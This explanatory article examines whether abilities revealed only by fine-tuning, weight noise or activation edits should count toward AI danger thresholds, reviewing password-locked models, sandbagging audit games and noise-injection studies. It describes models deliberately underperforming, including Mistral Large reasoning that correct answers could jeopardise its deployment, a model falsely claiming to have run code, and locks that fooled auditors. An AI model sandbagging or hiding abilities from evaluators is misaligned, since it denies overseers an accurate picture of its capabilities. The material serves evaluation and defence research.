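# Should capabilities that appear only under internal perturbation count toward danger thresholds?

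## Danger thresholds, capability tests and internal changes to a model

A danger threshold is a level of dangerous capability at which an AI developer or regulator requires stronger safeguards for a model or withholds it from release. Evaluators usually test whether a model has reached one by writing prompts and scoring the replies. But some models fail a task when prompted normally and succeed after an internal perturbation, which is a change to the model's weights, activations or sampling procedure rather than its prompt. Examples include adding random noise to the weights, editing the activations (the numbers the model computes on the way to an answer), training the model briefly on a few examples, and picking its words by an unusual procedure. An ability that appears only this way may be out of reach for everyone outside the developer's laboratory, or a moderately skilled attacker may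 be able to elicit it in an afternoon. Anyone who sets or applies a danger threshold has to decide whether to count such an ability toward it.

### One threshold, and how a score reaches it

One example of a danger threshold is OpenAI's "High" level for biology and chemistry, which the company has defined publicly and applied to real products. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), its rulebook for severe risks, a model reaches High if it can give novices (anyone with a basic technical background in the field) meaningful help in creating known biological or chemical threats. Helping an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat belongs to the next level, "Critical". OpenAI compares a model's help with what the same person could do with unlimited access to the tools of 2021, so a model that only repeats what a search engine would have returned that year does not reach High. The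 definition is based on a threat model, a stated account of who might cause harm with a model and with what access, skill and money. OpenAI may not offer a model that reaches High to outside users until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk.

No test directly measures whether a model meets that definition, so OpenAI works in steps. It first runs automated tests, each with an "indicative threshold", a score fixed beforehand as a sign that the model may have reached the level. An internal committee, the Safety Advisory Group, then reviews the results and weighs how sound the tests were. It can conclude that the model has or has not reached the level, or ask for deeper work such as laboratory studies or probing by outside experts. The group then makes a recommendation, and OpenAI's leadership decides. If the automated scores stay below their indicative thresholds, the group may recommend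 no further action.

Developers also sometimes assign a danger level before test results establish it. Fortune (2025) reported at the launch of ChatGPT agent, a tool that carries out tasks for users, that it was the first product OpenAI had classed as High for biological risk. OpenAI acknowledged that it had no definitive evidence that the agent could meaningfully help a novice cause severe harm, and described the classification as a precaution. It has since continued to class its leading models as High. The blogger Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes OpenAI's finding that both models it released that November meet the High level in biology. If a model already has the safeguards for High, it makes little practical difference whether a perturbation would also push it past that threshold. The question matters when a model tests somewhat below a threshold, especially if the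 developer plans to publish the weights.

Other developers work in broadly similar ways. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a survey by METR, a research nonprofit that tests AI models, covers the published policies of twelve companies. Nine of the twelve use capability thresholds, but only seven include a commitment to test in a way that does not underestimate what the model can do. The levels can also change. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported in August that OpenAI was revising its framework, though its November assessment still used the terms High and Critical.

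### Why a failed test gives only a lower bound

Completing a task shows that a model has the ability, but failure under a particular set of test conditions has several possible explanations. The model may lack the ability, or it may have refused, misunderstood a poorly worded prompt, or needed a tool that nobody supplied. It may also have been sandbagging, which means scoring below its real ability on a test, whether because of a prompt, its training or a strategy of its own. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), an industry body's account of testing practice, includes refusals and sandbagging among the things evaluators should rule out before they interpret a low score as a lack of capability.

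A little notation makes the problem exact. Elicitation is any effort to make a model show the most it can do on a task. Write s(M, e) for the score of model M under elicitation method e, and let E be the set of all the methods that matter. The capability that a threshold concerns is then

C(M) = the maximum of s(M, e) over every e in E.

Evaluators have time to try only a few of the methods in E. Leaving aside luck and measurement error, the best score they find may be lower than C(M) but cannot be higher. A test result is therefore a lower bound on C(M), and OpenAI treats every one-time elicitation effort that way. The Frontier Model Forum therefore says evaluators should leave a margin for better techniques, or treat a result as valid for a limited time, because people outside the company often find improvements soon after a release.

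C(M) depends on what goes into E as well as on the model. If E contains only one plain prompt, nearly every model with good safety training looks harmless because it declines to answer. If E contains every possible change to the weights, every large model looks dangerous, because those changes include retraining it on weapons research. Neither extreme helps someone decide on a release, so the limits that a developer sets on E, whether explicitly or by default, have to fall somewhere in between.

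Refusals first forced the industry to distinguish between what a model can do and what it does. When a chat model declines a question about growing a dangerous virus, the refusal doesn't show whether it could have answered. Developers therefore test a separate version that does not refuse, which they call "helpful-only" or "low-refusal". *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2025) defines the ideal version as one that refuses no queries and is at least about as capable as the public model on harmless topics. The paper notes that developers often train for helpfulness and refusal at the same time, so they may have no such version from an earlier stage of training and must build one specially. It also criticizes companies for using the term "low-refusal" without stating how often the model still refuses.

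The biosecurity organisation SecureBio tested GPT-6.2 Astra for OpenAI before its release, in several configurations built on the same underlying model. According to SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), the configurations with full public safeguards refused every request in a test of whether an AI agent can get around the screening of DNA orders. A "railfree" configuration, with no biological safeguards, refused none and scored 69.8%. Someone who saw only the first result would have learned that the safeguards held on that test, but not what the model could do without them. On its question-and-answer tests, SecureBio leaves refused questions out of the score. Scored this way, an early configuration reached about 61% on a virology test where the expert baseline is 21.6%. This correction is simple, but it assumes that the questions a model refuses are about as hard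 as the ones it answers, which may not be true.

If the developer trains the refusals away to make a helpful-only model, it has changed the weights, so the standard procedure for testing dangerous capabilities may already include an internal perturbation. The Frontier Model Forum also describes test versions with additional training in the capabilities of concern. It argues that even attackers with few resources can get past refusals, through jailbreaks (prompts written to defeat safety training) or basic retraining, so a test that stopped at the refusal would understate what they can obtain. The same argument would seem to apply to any other obstacle that an attacker could remove as easily. Helpful-only testing can still miss capabilities, because the model will attempt a question but may give a wrong answer even though the right one is recoverable from its weights.

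### Weights, activations and sampling

A language model consists mostly of a very long list of numbers called weights, which are set during training and stay fixed in ordinary use. Text enters the model as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. The model converts each token into a list of numbers and passes it through a stack of layers. Each layer uses its own weights to compute new numbers from those in the layer below. These intermediate numbers, called activations, are temporary and differ with every text the model processes.

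At the top of the stack the model computes a score z for each token in its vocabulary, and a formula converts the scores into probabilities. Token i gets the probability

p(i) = exp(z(i)/T) / Σ exp(z(j)/T),

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary and T is a setting called the temperature. Near zero, the highest-scoring token almost always wins; a larger T gives unlikely tokens more of a chance. The sampling procedure picks one token according to these probabilities, adds it to the text, and the whole computation starts again for the next. Most of what the model could have written at each step never appears.

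There are thus four places where someone can intervene:

| What changes | Examples | Who can usually do it |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | Rewording a question, adding worked examples, a jailbreak | Anyone who can use the model |
| Sampling | Drawing many answers, raising the temperature, starting from an unlikely first token | Ordinary users can ask again; paying developers can often adjust some settings; holders of the weights have full control |
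| Activations | Adding a chosen list of numbers to one layer's output while the model runs | Holders of the weights |
| Weights | Further training, random noise | Customers of a fine-tuning service (further training only); holders of the weights |

The third row describes activation steering. The experimenter replaces a layer's output h with h + αv, where v is a direction that seems to correspond to some behaviour and α sets the strength. The model returns to its original state when the experimenter stops adding v, whereas changes to the weights persist. Fine-tuning, which is further training of a finished model on a small set of examples or rewards, moves the weights in a direction that improves performance on those examples. Noise moves the weights in a random direction, so it is surprising that it sometimes helps.

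The last column matters because attackers can only use the interventions available to them. Bowen and colleagues list the main routes around a model's safeguards. An ordinary user can try jailbreaks. Some companies also sell fine-tuning as a service, which lets a customer upload examples and use the retrained model without holding a copy of it. Providers usually screen the uploads, but researchers have repeatedly got harmful training data past the screening. Fine-tuning changes the weights, but the customer still can't add noise to them or steer activations, because that requires having the weights. The developer has them, as would a thief or a disloyal employee. If the model is open-weight, anyone can download and modify them.

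The same hidden ability can therefore matter a great deal for one release and hardly at all for another. If a model has dangerous capabilities but refuses reliably, Bowen and colleagues would accept offering it through a restricted online service but would oppose giving outsiders its weights. The Frontier Model Forum likewise advises evaluators to match their effort to what the relevant attackers could realistically achieve. This advice is sensible, but access can change. A company may open a fine-tuning service a year after launch, thieves may take the weights, and nobody can recall weights once they are public. Developers may also have reasons to perturb a model besides imitating attackers. A developer who suspects sandbagging may want to steer activations or add noise to learn what the model can do, even if no outsider will ever be able to repeat the procedure.

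### WMDP, the usual stand-in

Much of the research on hidden capabilities measures them with one public test, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, or WMDP. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) created it in *The WMDP Benchmark* because the tests that companies and governments used were private, which left outside researchers with little to work on. It covers knowledge related to biological, chemical and cyber weapons. An early version had 4,157 questions, and the set now in general use has 3,668. Each question has four possible answers, so guessing scores about 25%, and on the full set chance would rarely shift that by more than 1.5 percentage points. If a model guesses on every question it can't otherwise answer, a score of s means that it can answer roughly (s − 0.25)/0.75 of the questions without guessing, which is about one in fifteen at a score of 30% and half at 62.5%.

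WMDP is a deliberate proxy for dangerous knowledge. To avoid publishing a manual for attackers, Li and colleagues removed sensitive and export-controlled material and asked about knowledge that is closely related to the dangerous kind, leads up to it or forms part of it. They write that a model with a low score probably lacks the knowledge to help an attacker, but a model with a high score may still be harmless because it may be unable to put the pieces together in the right order. The Frontier Model Forum adds that benchmarks in general leave out practical obstacles such as obtaining materials.

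If a model scores 28% on WMDP and a slight perturbation of its weights raises the score to 60%, it was wrong to infer from the low score that the model lacked the knowledge, unless the perturbation itself supplied it. But the higher score is still weak evidence that the ability is dangerous. It does not come close to showing that a novice could build anything with the model's help, which is what OpenAI's High level requires.

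### Eliciting, teaching and the question

Eliciting an ability means bringing out something the model already has, rather than teaching it something new. A latent capability is an ability that the model does not show under normal prompting but does show after a change too small to have taught the model that ability.

This distinction does not match the four rows of the table. A long prompt containing a laboratory manual can teach the model something, at least for the length of a conversation, while a small random change to the weights can teach it almost nothing. Fine-tuning may teach it a lot or very little, depending on the examples and how many there are. So a developer has to decide which changes to the prompt, the sampling, the activations and the weights evaluators may make before they compare the model's score with the threshold. It cannot settle what belongs in E by counting prompts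 and excluding internal changes, particularly when its own helpful-only model may be the product of an internal change.

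## Password-locked models: fine-tuning recovers an ability hidden on purpose

When fine-tuning raises a low score, testers usually can't tell whether they elicited an ability or taught one, because they don't know what the model could do beforehand. In *Password-locked models*, Roger (2023) proposed a way around this. Someone deliberately hides an ability in a model and keeps the means of revealing it, and testers try to recover the ability without those means. Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) turned the proposal into a full experiment in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, and later studies have reused their method.

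### How to lock a model

A password-locked model shows an ability only when a password is in the prompt. To build one, the researchers need a strong model that supplies good answers and a much weaker one that supplies bad answers. For mathematics, Greenblatt and colleagues used Deepseek-7B-Math, which has about seven billion weights, and Pythia-1B, which has about one billion. They first fine-tuned Pythia on the strong model's answers so that it would at least attempt the problems, but it remained very bad at them. They then fine-tuned Deepseek on a mixture of two kinds of example:

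D = {(x, weak answer to x)} ∪ {(password + x + password, strong answer to x)}.

The model learns to answer a problem without the password as Pythia would, and to answer well when the password appears before and after the problem. The password was "This problem is quite special, read it carefully!" In 80% of the examples with weak answers, the researchers inserted a wrong password, such as a chess opening or a remark about swordfish, so the model had to learn the particular password and could not just react to any odd sentence.

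The researchers now know two scores for the same model, one with the password and one without. They then try to raise the second score without using the password, and they test the result on problems that played no part in the locking. The share of the hidden performance that a method recovers is

R = (score after elicitation − locked score) / (password score − locked score).

R is 0 if the method recovered none of the hidden ability and 1 if it recovered everything the password reveals. Nobody can calculate R for an ordinary model, because its best possible score is unknown. In a locked model, the password score serves as that maximum, so a low R is evidence that the elicitation method is weak, not that the model lacks the ability.

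### Recovery from good demonstrations

The main method was supervised fine-tuning, which means training the model on problems paired with answers that it should imitate. These pairs are called demonstrations. Greenblatt and colleagues tried it on four tasks:

| Task | Locked model | Model it imitates without the password | Source of demonstrations | Distinct demonstrations needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
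| Writing code | Deepseek-7B-Coder | Pythia-1B | GPT-4 | Often one, for most of the gap |
| Mathematics problems (MATH) | Deepseek-7B-Math | Pythia-1B | GPT-4 | Often one, for most of the gap |
| Explaining the mistake in a piece of code | Deepseek-7B-Coder | Pythia-1B | GPT-4 | A few, but the score stays well below the password score |
| Multiple-choice questions on many subjects (MMLU) | Mistral-7B | Pythia-7B | Answer key | A few hundred, for most of the gap |

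The locked model solved about 3% of mathematics problems without the password and about 45% with it, and fine-tuning brought it back to about 45%. Putting worked examples in the prompt did not help, and guessed passwords helped only when they were very close to the real one.

The multiple-choice result probably differs because each demonstration is a single letter. A full solution gives the model more to learn from and is harder to memorise. WMDP is also multiple-choice, so a tester who fine-tuned on only a handful of its questions could miss knowledge that a few hundred would bring out.

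Training on one demonstration can involve many steps. With a single example, Greenblatt and colleagues tried passing it through the model 256, 512 and 1,024 times, and reported whichever number of passes gave the best average test score. Choosing the best result this way slightly inflates the reported score. Because one example can be reused so many times, a limit on the number of examples would not limit how much the training can change the weights.

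The quality of the demonstrations mattered more than the quantity. Fine-tuning on reference explanations of coding mistakes did not fully recover the hidden ability, because the researchers had improved that ability with reinforcement learning and the model could write better explanations than the references. Training on the strong model's own answers closed the gap. Demonstrations from Llama-7B, a weaker model, raised the locked models above Llama-7B's own level but often left them far below their score with the password, and adding more did not help. Greenblatt and colleagues point out that Anthropic had tested Claude 3 for dangerous abilities by fine-tuning it on demonstrations from an earlier Claude, and they think their result weakens the conclusions from such a test.

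### Demonstrations from another subject

Testers may have good demonstrations for only part of what they want to measure. Greenblatt and colleagues therefore trained locked models on 512 demonstrations from one subject and tested them on others. In mathematics, examples from one branch restored performance in every branch. A model locked on both coding and mathematics recovered on both after training on either. Transfer between subjects on the multiple-choice test was less consistent.

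The researchers then gave each subject its own password and trained the model to answer badly when given another subject's password. Demonstrations from one subject still unlocked the others, although these locks were weaker to begin with. They suggest that giving correct answers in general is more salient to the model than giving correct answers about biology in particular, so training on one subject brings back correct answers in others too.

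This transfer has limits. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a contest, involving the UK AI Security Institute, FAR.AI and Anthropic, in which one team locked models and another tried to identify which ones were underperforming. Both locked models started from Llama-3.3-70B, about ten times the size of the models in the 2024 experiment. One, code-named Cedar, underperformed on many kinds of task, and training it on a single worked answer from each of most of the tasks improved its scores on the others. The other, Oak, underperformed only on hacking exercises, and its trigger was the indentation in the list of tools it could use. Training Oak on general reasoning raised its reasoning score by 7 percentage points but did not change its hacking score. Oak already behaved much the same on reasoning tasks with or without the trigger, so training on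 those tasks had little underperformance to remove.

For a danger threshold, Oak is the more worrying case. If a developer fine-tunes a model on harmless coursework and its weapons-related scores don't jump, the model may still have a narrow lock. Testing for one requires fine-tuning on demonstrations of the dangerous task or something very close to it, and these may be hard to write or unwise to circulate.

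### When testers can judge answers but not write them

Reinforcement learning can be used when nobody can supply a good demonstration of a task, as long as testers can recognise a good answer. The model produces answers, a grader marks each one right (1) or wrong (0), and training makes the better answers more likely. In one version, expert iteration, Greenblatt and colleagues had the locked model answer 640 problems, kept the best 64 answers, fine-tuned the model on those and repeated the cycle 50 times. In another, they had the model give two answers to each problem and trained it to prefer the better one.

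Both versions recovered most of the hidden performance in coding and in explaining mistakes when the locked model's weak answers were good enough to start from. They did much worse in mathematics, where the model imitated Pythia-1B. If 3% of answers are right, a round of 640 contains about 19 correct ones, and wrong answers fill the other 45 places in the next training set. Reinforcement learning also failed when the researchers trained the locked model to produce random tokens instead of weak answers. If each answer had a 1 in 100,000 chance of being right, all 32,000 attempts in a run of expert iteration would have only about a 27% chance (1 − 0.99999³²⁰⁰⁰) of producing even one success to reinforce.

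Roger had run into the same difficulty in 2023 with small models that added lists of numbers. Without the password, the models left out every number after the sixth, and reinforcement learning barely improved their accuracy on longer lists. Roger thought more training and skill might have solved this task, but expected that someone could build a similar one that would defeat the method. In a second task, writing enthusiastic product reviews, reinforcement learning succeeded easily. But it succeeded just as easily with a model that had no lock and had trained only on reviews of three stars or fewer, so this success isn't evidence that the method can undo a lock.

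Testers can also combine the two methods. Greenblatt and colleagues fine-tuned locked models on a few answers of middling quality and then applied reinforcement learning. This often reached a high score in fewer steps, and it worked best when they stopped the fine-tuning early. Ryd and colleagues (2026) have since studied weak demonstrations followed by reinforcement learning, and *Activation Flow* (Tan, Le and Williams-King, 2026) lists this approach among the current ways to elicit a hidden ability. It suits dangerous tasks on which testers can write only mediocre answers. A model that ends up better than its demonstrations can't simply have copied them, but the few examples alone can't explain the result either, because reinforcement learning adds thousands of graded attempts.

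### Could a few examples have taught the skill?

In a locked model, the password proves that the ability was there before the fine-tuning. An ordinary model has no password, and Greenblatt and colleagues acknowledge that fine-tuning one may reintroduce a capability instead of eliciting it. To apply their result to ordinary models, a tester has to reason from the amount of training. A handful of examples is too few to teach programming, so a model that programs well afterwards must already have had most of the skill.

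Their own experiment offers some support for this. Before locking any model, they trained Pythia-1B on the strong model's answers to a tenth of the mathematics problems, about 1,250 of them, and it still solved almost none, whereas the locked Deepseek model recovered after training on one answer. This is only a rough control, because Pythia is much smaller and may learn more slowly. The transfer between subjects is better evidence, since algebra solutions contain no instruction in writing code.

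In one task from the contest that Taylor and colleagues ran, however, a single example did teach the answer. The models played noughts and crosses against a program that always made the same moves. After training on one successful game, most of them scored close to 100%, including models that had never been locked, because they could repeat the moves they had seen. When a test rewards a fixed response, the number of training examples is therefore a poor guide to whether training recovered an ability or taught the answer. A tester needs to check that the demonstration doesn't contain the solution to the test before inferring anything from a jump in the score.

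Training on one demonstration improved Oak's hacking score by about 35 percentage points, whereas the password improved it by only 13. That makes R about 2.7, which should be impossible if the password restores Oak's full ability and the training only removes the lock. Either the password did not restore Oak's full ability, or the demonstration taught it something. Models without a lock sometimes improved too. One gained 10 points on a set of hard science questions, and the small reference model gained 10 points on reasoning tasks after training on a single piece of code. Taylor and colleagues therefore recommend this kind of training for removing underperformance, but warn that it produces false alarms when testers use it to detect deliberate underperformance.

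A false alarm of that sort matters less for a threshold decision. If a model could always have scored 10 points higher, an attacker with the same access can obtain those points whether or not anyone hid the ability. The developer still needs to know how much of the gain came from the examples, because an attacker would need equally good examples to get that part of it.

One way to tell whether fine-tuning revealed a behaviour or taught it is to give a comparison model the same training. Roger suggested in 2023 that testers might restrict fine-tuning so that it could elicit abilities without teaching much. Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026) tried something similar in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, letting training change only a small, randomly chosen fraction of the trainable weights. They planted five bad habits, such as praising faulty reasoning,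 in copies of one model, so that each habit appeared only when the instructions implied that nobody would review the answers. Ten prompt-based attacks could not distinguish these copies from controls. Fine-tuning on 450 examples of the habit did distinguish them when it updated 5% of the trainable weights, because the copies picked up the habit faster than the controls. When training could change too many of the weights, the controls caught up.

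The method also worked on a habit that nobody had planted. Qwen3.6-35B, an open-weight model, sometimes claims to have run code it has not run. When fine-tuning could change only 5% of the trainable weights, this habit reached 64% of the level produced by unrestricted fine-tuning. The figure was 0% for angry outbursts and for recommending hard drugs, two habits that an earlier search had not found in the model. This is good evidence that the speed of learning, compared with a control, can reveal what was already in a model, but it is less certain that the same holds for skills. Kane and colleagues studied things the models could already do but rarely did, and they have not measured how often the method gives a wrong answer. Other researchers have tried to measure how much information the training supplies, which avoids the need for a control.

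### Are the locks too shallow?

Greenblatt and colleagues used fine-tuning to make most of their locks and then to remove them. As they note, earlier research had found that fine-tuning often changes a model only superficially, in ways that further training easily undoes. If so, their locks may be much easier to break than whatever hides an ability in an ordinary model.

Some of their own results suggest that almost any further training can disturb such a lock. On two of the four tasks, training the locked model on more of the weak model's answers slightly raised its score. Those answers contained little that could have improved the model, so the training must have weakened the lock. The effect was too small to account for the main findings.

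To test the objection directly, the researchers trained very small models, with 18 million weights, to apply chains of simple functions to short lists of numbers. Some models learned every function first and were locked later by fine-tuning. Others were trained with the lock from the start, so an unlocked version never existed. The models locked from the start needed two to four times as many demonstrations to recover to the same extent, and among the fine-tuned locks, those made with more data were harder to remove. Even so, a small number of demonstrations was enough to remove every lock. The objection therefore has some merit, but a factor of two to four would not change the main conclusion if it held for large models. It is unknown whether it does, because nobody in the project had the computing power to train a large model from scratch with a lock in it.

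Later work used larger models and other kinds of lock, with similar results. Tan and colleagues locked three models by training and three with a prompt instructing the model to underperform. Fine-tuning on 40 correct labels raised the average score on a four-choice science test from 5% to 88%, against 92% for the unlocked models, so R was about 0.95. Editing the activations without fine-tuning reached 85%. But random guessing would score 25% on such a test, so a model that scores 5% must be recognising many of the right answers and avoiding them. It may need only a small change to start choosing them, which could explain why 40 labels were enough here when removing the 2024 multiple-choice lock took hundreds.

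Cedar was much better disguised. Taylor and colleagues trained it to reproduce the full token probabilities of a model about a ninth of its size, and its mistakes looked like those of a genuinely weaker system. After 160 hours without access to training, the investigating team concluded that Cedar was the only one of five models fit for release. One demonstration then restored its hidden performance, which shows that a lock can be easy to remove even when it is very hard to notice.

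The type of training also matters. Taylor and colleagues tried training the locked models to stop refusing harmful requests, which resembles how developers produce a helpful-only version. This training improved neither Cedar nor Oak on the tasks where they underperformed, although a single correct demonstration improved both. Two earlier studies reported success with training against refusals, possibly because their training examples were closer to the tests.

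Greenblatt and colleagues are cautious about extending their results to abilities that nobody hid. A locked model follows a simple rule that depends on a password, and it was trained to perform well on every prompt that contained one, so fine-tuning only has to make that existing behaviour the default. An ability that arises incidentally may be less salient and depend on context in more complicated ways, and they expect that recovering it would take more examples. In a commentary on the experiment, Roger and Greenblatt say one reason for optimism is that more capable models generally learn from fewer examples. None of these experiments shows how well fine-tuning would work if a model, or a developer with something to hide, resisted it.

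The locking procedure may also affect the results. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, examined 80 published models that other researchers had trained to follow a hidden decision rule. The quality of the models' general conversation had fallen to about 86% of the original's, and their written reasoning had become easy to tell apart from the original's. Retraining with a gentler method repaired much of the damage, and where it did, one common tool for reading a model's activations also recovered the hidden rule more often. The study did not test whether fine-tuning removes locks, but its results suggest that a recovery rate from one set of artificial models partly reflects how those models were built.

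Password-locked models also differ from the models that make danger thresholds hard to apply, because a prompt, the password, can bring out their hidden abilities. Greenblatt and colleagues say that a model has a capability if some reasonable prompt brings it out, meaning a prompt that doesn't itself supply the skill. The password counts as such a prompt, so every ability they hid meets this definition. The definition excludes abilities that only fine-tuning can reach, although Greenblatt and colleagues note that anyone with access to the weights or to a fine-tuning service could exploit those too. Their experiment is therefore strong evidence that fine-tuning can find abilities that an unknown prompt would have revealed, but it gives much weaker support for treating an ability as already present when no prompt can produce it.

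## Noise in the weights and edits to the activations

When fine-tuning raises a score, the training examples may have supplied some of the skill. Random noise can't supply skill, because it contains no information about any subject. If a model fails a chemistry test but passes a fair version of it after someone adds random numbers to its weights, the model already had the chemistry knowledge. An edit to the activations is slightly weaker evidence, since someone has to choose the edit, but it can be far too small to contain the answers. Both methods could therefore reveal a latent capability that no prompt brings out. In practice, though, noise can raise a score without revealing any capability, and the most successful activation edits depend on information that an evaluator may not have.

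### Why damage might help

Training adjusts a model's weights together, so that each layer's output suits the layers above it. Adding Gaussian noise (random numbers that cluster around zero) shifts every weight slightly from its trained value. The errors build up from layer to layer, and with enough noise the model produces gibberish. If a model is already performing as well as it can, noise should lower its score or leave it unchanged.

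A sandbagging model has to take the extra step of registering an instruction or trigger and then avoiding the answer it would otherwise give. Noise in the weights damages both this suppression and the underlying knowledge, so the method works only if the suppression is more fragile. In that case, a moderate amount of noise breaks the suppression first, and the model's score rises before more noise lowers it.

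Tice, Kreer and colleagues (2024), in *Noise Injection Reveals Hidden Capabilities of Sandbagging Language Models*, tested the idea on eight models, the largest of which was Mistral Large, with 120 billion weights. They drew a random number for each weight from a distribution with standard deviation σ and raised σ from 0 to 0.01 in steps of 0.0001, because the models became incoherent beyond that. They ran the sweep with five random seeds, so a single test covered about 500 noised copies. Their measure was the improvement ratio

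φ = m/b,

where b is the score without noise and m is the best score of any noised copy. In most of the tests a prompt told the model to underperform, and two of the models had password locks. These are some of the results on WMDP:

| Model | Cause of the underperformance | φ when doing its best | φ when underperforming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | Prompt | 1.07 | 1.18 |
| Mistral-7B | Prompt | 1.05 | 2.48 |
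| Phi-3-medium | Prompt | 1.05 | 2.58 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | Prompt | 1.05 | 2.04 |
| Mistral-7B | Password lock | 1.01 | 3.12 |

Across all models and tests, φ ranged from 1.00 to 1.14 for models doing their best and from 1.18 to 10.3 for models that were underperforming. In 82% of cases, a single seed produced a larger rise in an underperforming model than any seed had produced in the same model when it was trying.

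The ratio exaggerates some of these rises. Phi-3-medium had the φ of 10.3, on a school science test with four options per question. No score can exceed 100%, so it must have started below 10%, far under the 25% that guessing would give, because its prompt had told it to get the vast majority of questions wrong. Noise can raise the φ of such a model a good deal just by making its answers random. A locked model that went from 8% to 25% would have a φ of 3.1, but it would now be guessing, so the noise would not have recovered its hidden knowledge.

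The result for Mistral Large is more persuasive because nobody told that model to underperform. Before each school mathematics problem, the researchers had it read a developer's note warning that if it scored above 5% on arithmetic, its developers would not deploy it and would remove its knowledge of arithmetic. The instructions asked it to do its best. It solved 20 of 30 problems, and in some of its wrong answers it reasoned that a correct answer might jeopardize its deployment. Two copies with added noise solved all 30 and did not mention the note.

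Luck does not plausibly explain this. If a copy's average accuracy were still two thirds, its chance of solving all 30 would be at most (2/3)³⁰, or about 1 in 190,000, and the chance that any of 500 copies did so would be below 0.3%. But this was one run on 30 problems, and the model returned to full performance when Tice and colleagues deleted a phrase reminding it that its answers were being monitored. An evaluator who varied the prompt might have found the same ability without changing the weights.

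*Adding noise to a sandbagging model can reveal its true capabilities*, a small replication, told Qwen2.5-1.5B to do badly on 350 school mathematics problems and added noise to the model with ten seeds. Only some of the seeds raised the score. The model had mostly underperformed by skipping its working and guessing a number, and the noised copies that did better were the ones that guessed less often. In this case the noise seems to have disrupted a habit of not trying, which is a fairly shallow form of concealment.

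### The best of fifty guesses

An evaluator who tries many perturbations and reports the best one will see a rise even if the model knows nothing. Take a test of 100 questions with four options each. A model that guesses gets 25 right on average, with a standard deviation of

√(100 × 0.25 × 0.75) ≈ 4.33.

Now suppose that the evaluator makes 50 noised copies and that each one guesses independently. The largest of 50 draws from a normal distribution lies, on average, about 2.25 standard deviations above the mean, so the expected best score is

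25 + 2.25 × 4.33 ≈ 34.7.

The evaluator would see the score rise from 25% to about 35%, a φ of 1.39, even though the model has no ability. After the usual correction for guessing, 35% on WMDP would suggest that the model knew about one answer in eight. With 500 independent copies, the expected best score is about 38%. Real copies are not fully independent, because copies that differ by a little noise give many of the same answers, so these figures are closer to upper bounds than to predictions.

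Five of the 24 ratios that Tice and colleagues reported for underperforming models are below 1.39. The differences were still statistically significant when they compared repeated runs with runs of the same models doing their best, so a ratio below 1.39 does not make a result a fluke. But those comparison models all had the knowledge, and noise harms a model with a good score enough to cancel most of the gain from luck. Noise does no such harm to a model that already scores near chance, so nothing offsets the luck. This is the case evaluators care about, because a score near chance would lead them to conclude that a model lacks dangerous knowledge.

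The main protection against lucky guessing is to choose the perturbation on one set of questions and score it on another. On fresh questions, the luckiest of 50 guessing copies is expected to score 25%, whereas a copy that has really lost its suppression keeps its gain. Tice and colleagues scored the best copy on the same questions they had used to select it. Longer tests also help. On all 3,668 WMDP questions, the standard deviation under guessing is only 0.7 percentage points, and the best of 50 copies should reach just 26.6%.

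If there are too few questions to split, the evaluator can require a higher score to account for the number of copies tested. To keep the risk of a false alarm at 5% across 50 copies, the best score on the 100-question test would need to be about 40%. Alternatively, the evaluator can mark all the copies' answers against a shuffled answer key, note the best score, and repeat this many times with new shuffles. This shows how high the best copy would score by luck, without running the model again.

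On multiple-choice tests, a perturbed model may also start giving the same letter every time. If 32 of the 100 correct answers are C, a copy that always answers C scores 32%. Shuffling the order of the options for each question removes this advantage. *Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging* (2026) describes a similar bias, a pull toward particular answer positions in models told to underperform.

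### Trained locks, and models with nothing to hide

Later tests suggest that noise works mainly on models that are underperforming because of a prompt. After the contest between teams that hid abilities and teams that looked for them, Taylor and colleagues tried noise on the contest's two locked models, Cedar and Oak. On tasks where a model was underperforming, the best noised score averaged 1.09 times the original, with a standard deviation of 0.12. On tasks where it performed well, the average was 1.04, with a standard deviation of 0.08. The difference is statistically significant, but the two ranges overlap so much that an evaluator can learn very little from the ratio for a single task. The researchers had seen ratios of about 2 in models that were underperforming because of a prompt. They also note that the many repeated runs become expensive when each task is long.

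In *Eliciting Sandbagged LLM Capability via Structural Interventions on Attention-Head Functional Networks*, Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues (2026) tuned the noise on 400 separate questions, so their scores are not inflated by picking the best of many noised runs. When a prompt caused the underperformance, noise raised the WMDP score of Qwen3-32B from about 30% to 49%. It raised the score of Llama-3.3-70B from 14.5% to 24.7%, which is no better than guessing, and lowered the score of GPT-OSS-20B. Two password-locked versions of Mistral scored about 15% with noise. A noise test that reveals no hidden capability is therefore weak evidence that a model has none, especially if the underperformance was trained in.

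A rise is also less conclusive than Tice and colleagues assumed. They took it as a principle that noise should almost never improve a model much if it is already showing its true ability. Gan and Isola (2026), in *Neural Thickets*, found otherwise when they made 1,000 random changes to the weights of ordinary models of various sizes. They measured the share of changes that raise a score s by at least a margin m,

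δ(m) = P[s(θ + ε) ≥ s(θ) + m],

where θ stands for the weights and ε for the noise. At half a billion weights, almost every change made the model worse. The share of helpful changes rose steadily with size, and the 32-billion model had many better versions of itself nearby. Most of these were specialists that did better on one task and worse on others.

Gan and Isola turned this into a method that generates up to 5,000 noised copies, keeps the 50 that do best on a small training set, and has those vote on each new question. The new questions played no part in the selection, so luck does not explain the gains, which roughly matched those of standard training methods. Some of the improvement was in reasoning, and some was only in putting answers in a form that the grader accepted. In a reply, *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations* (2026) reports substantial gains from adding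 a fixed random bias to the model's output scores without changing the weights. On that account, much of the benefit comes from producing varied answers, filtering them and voting.

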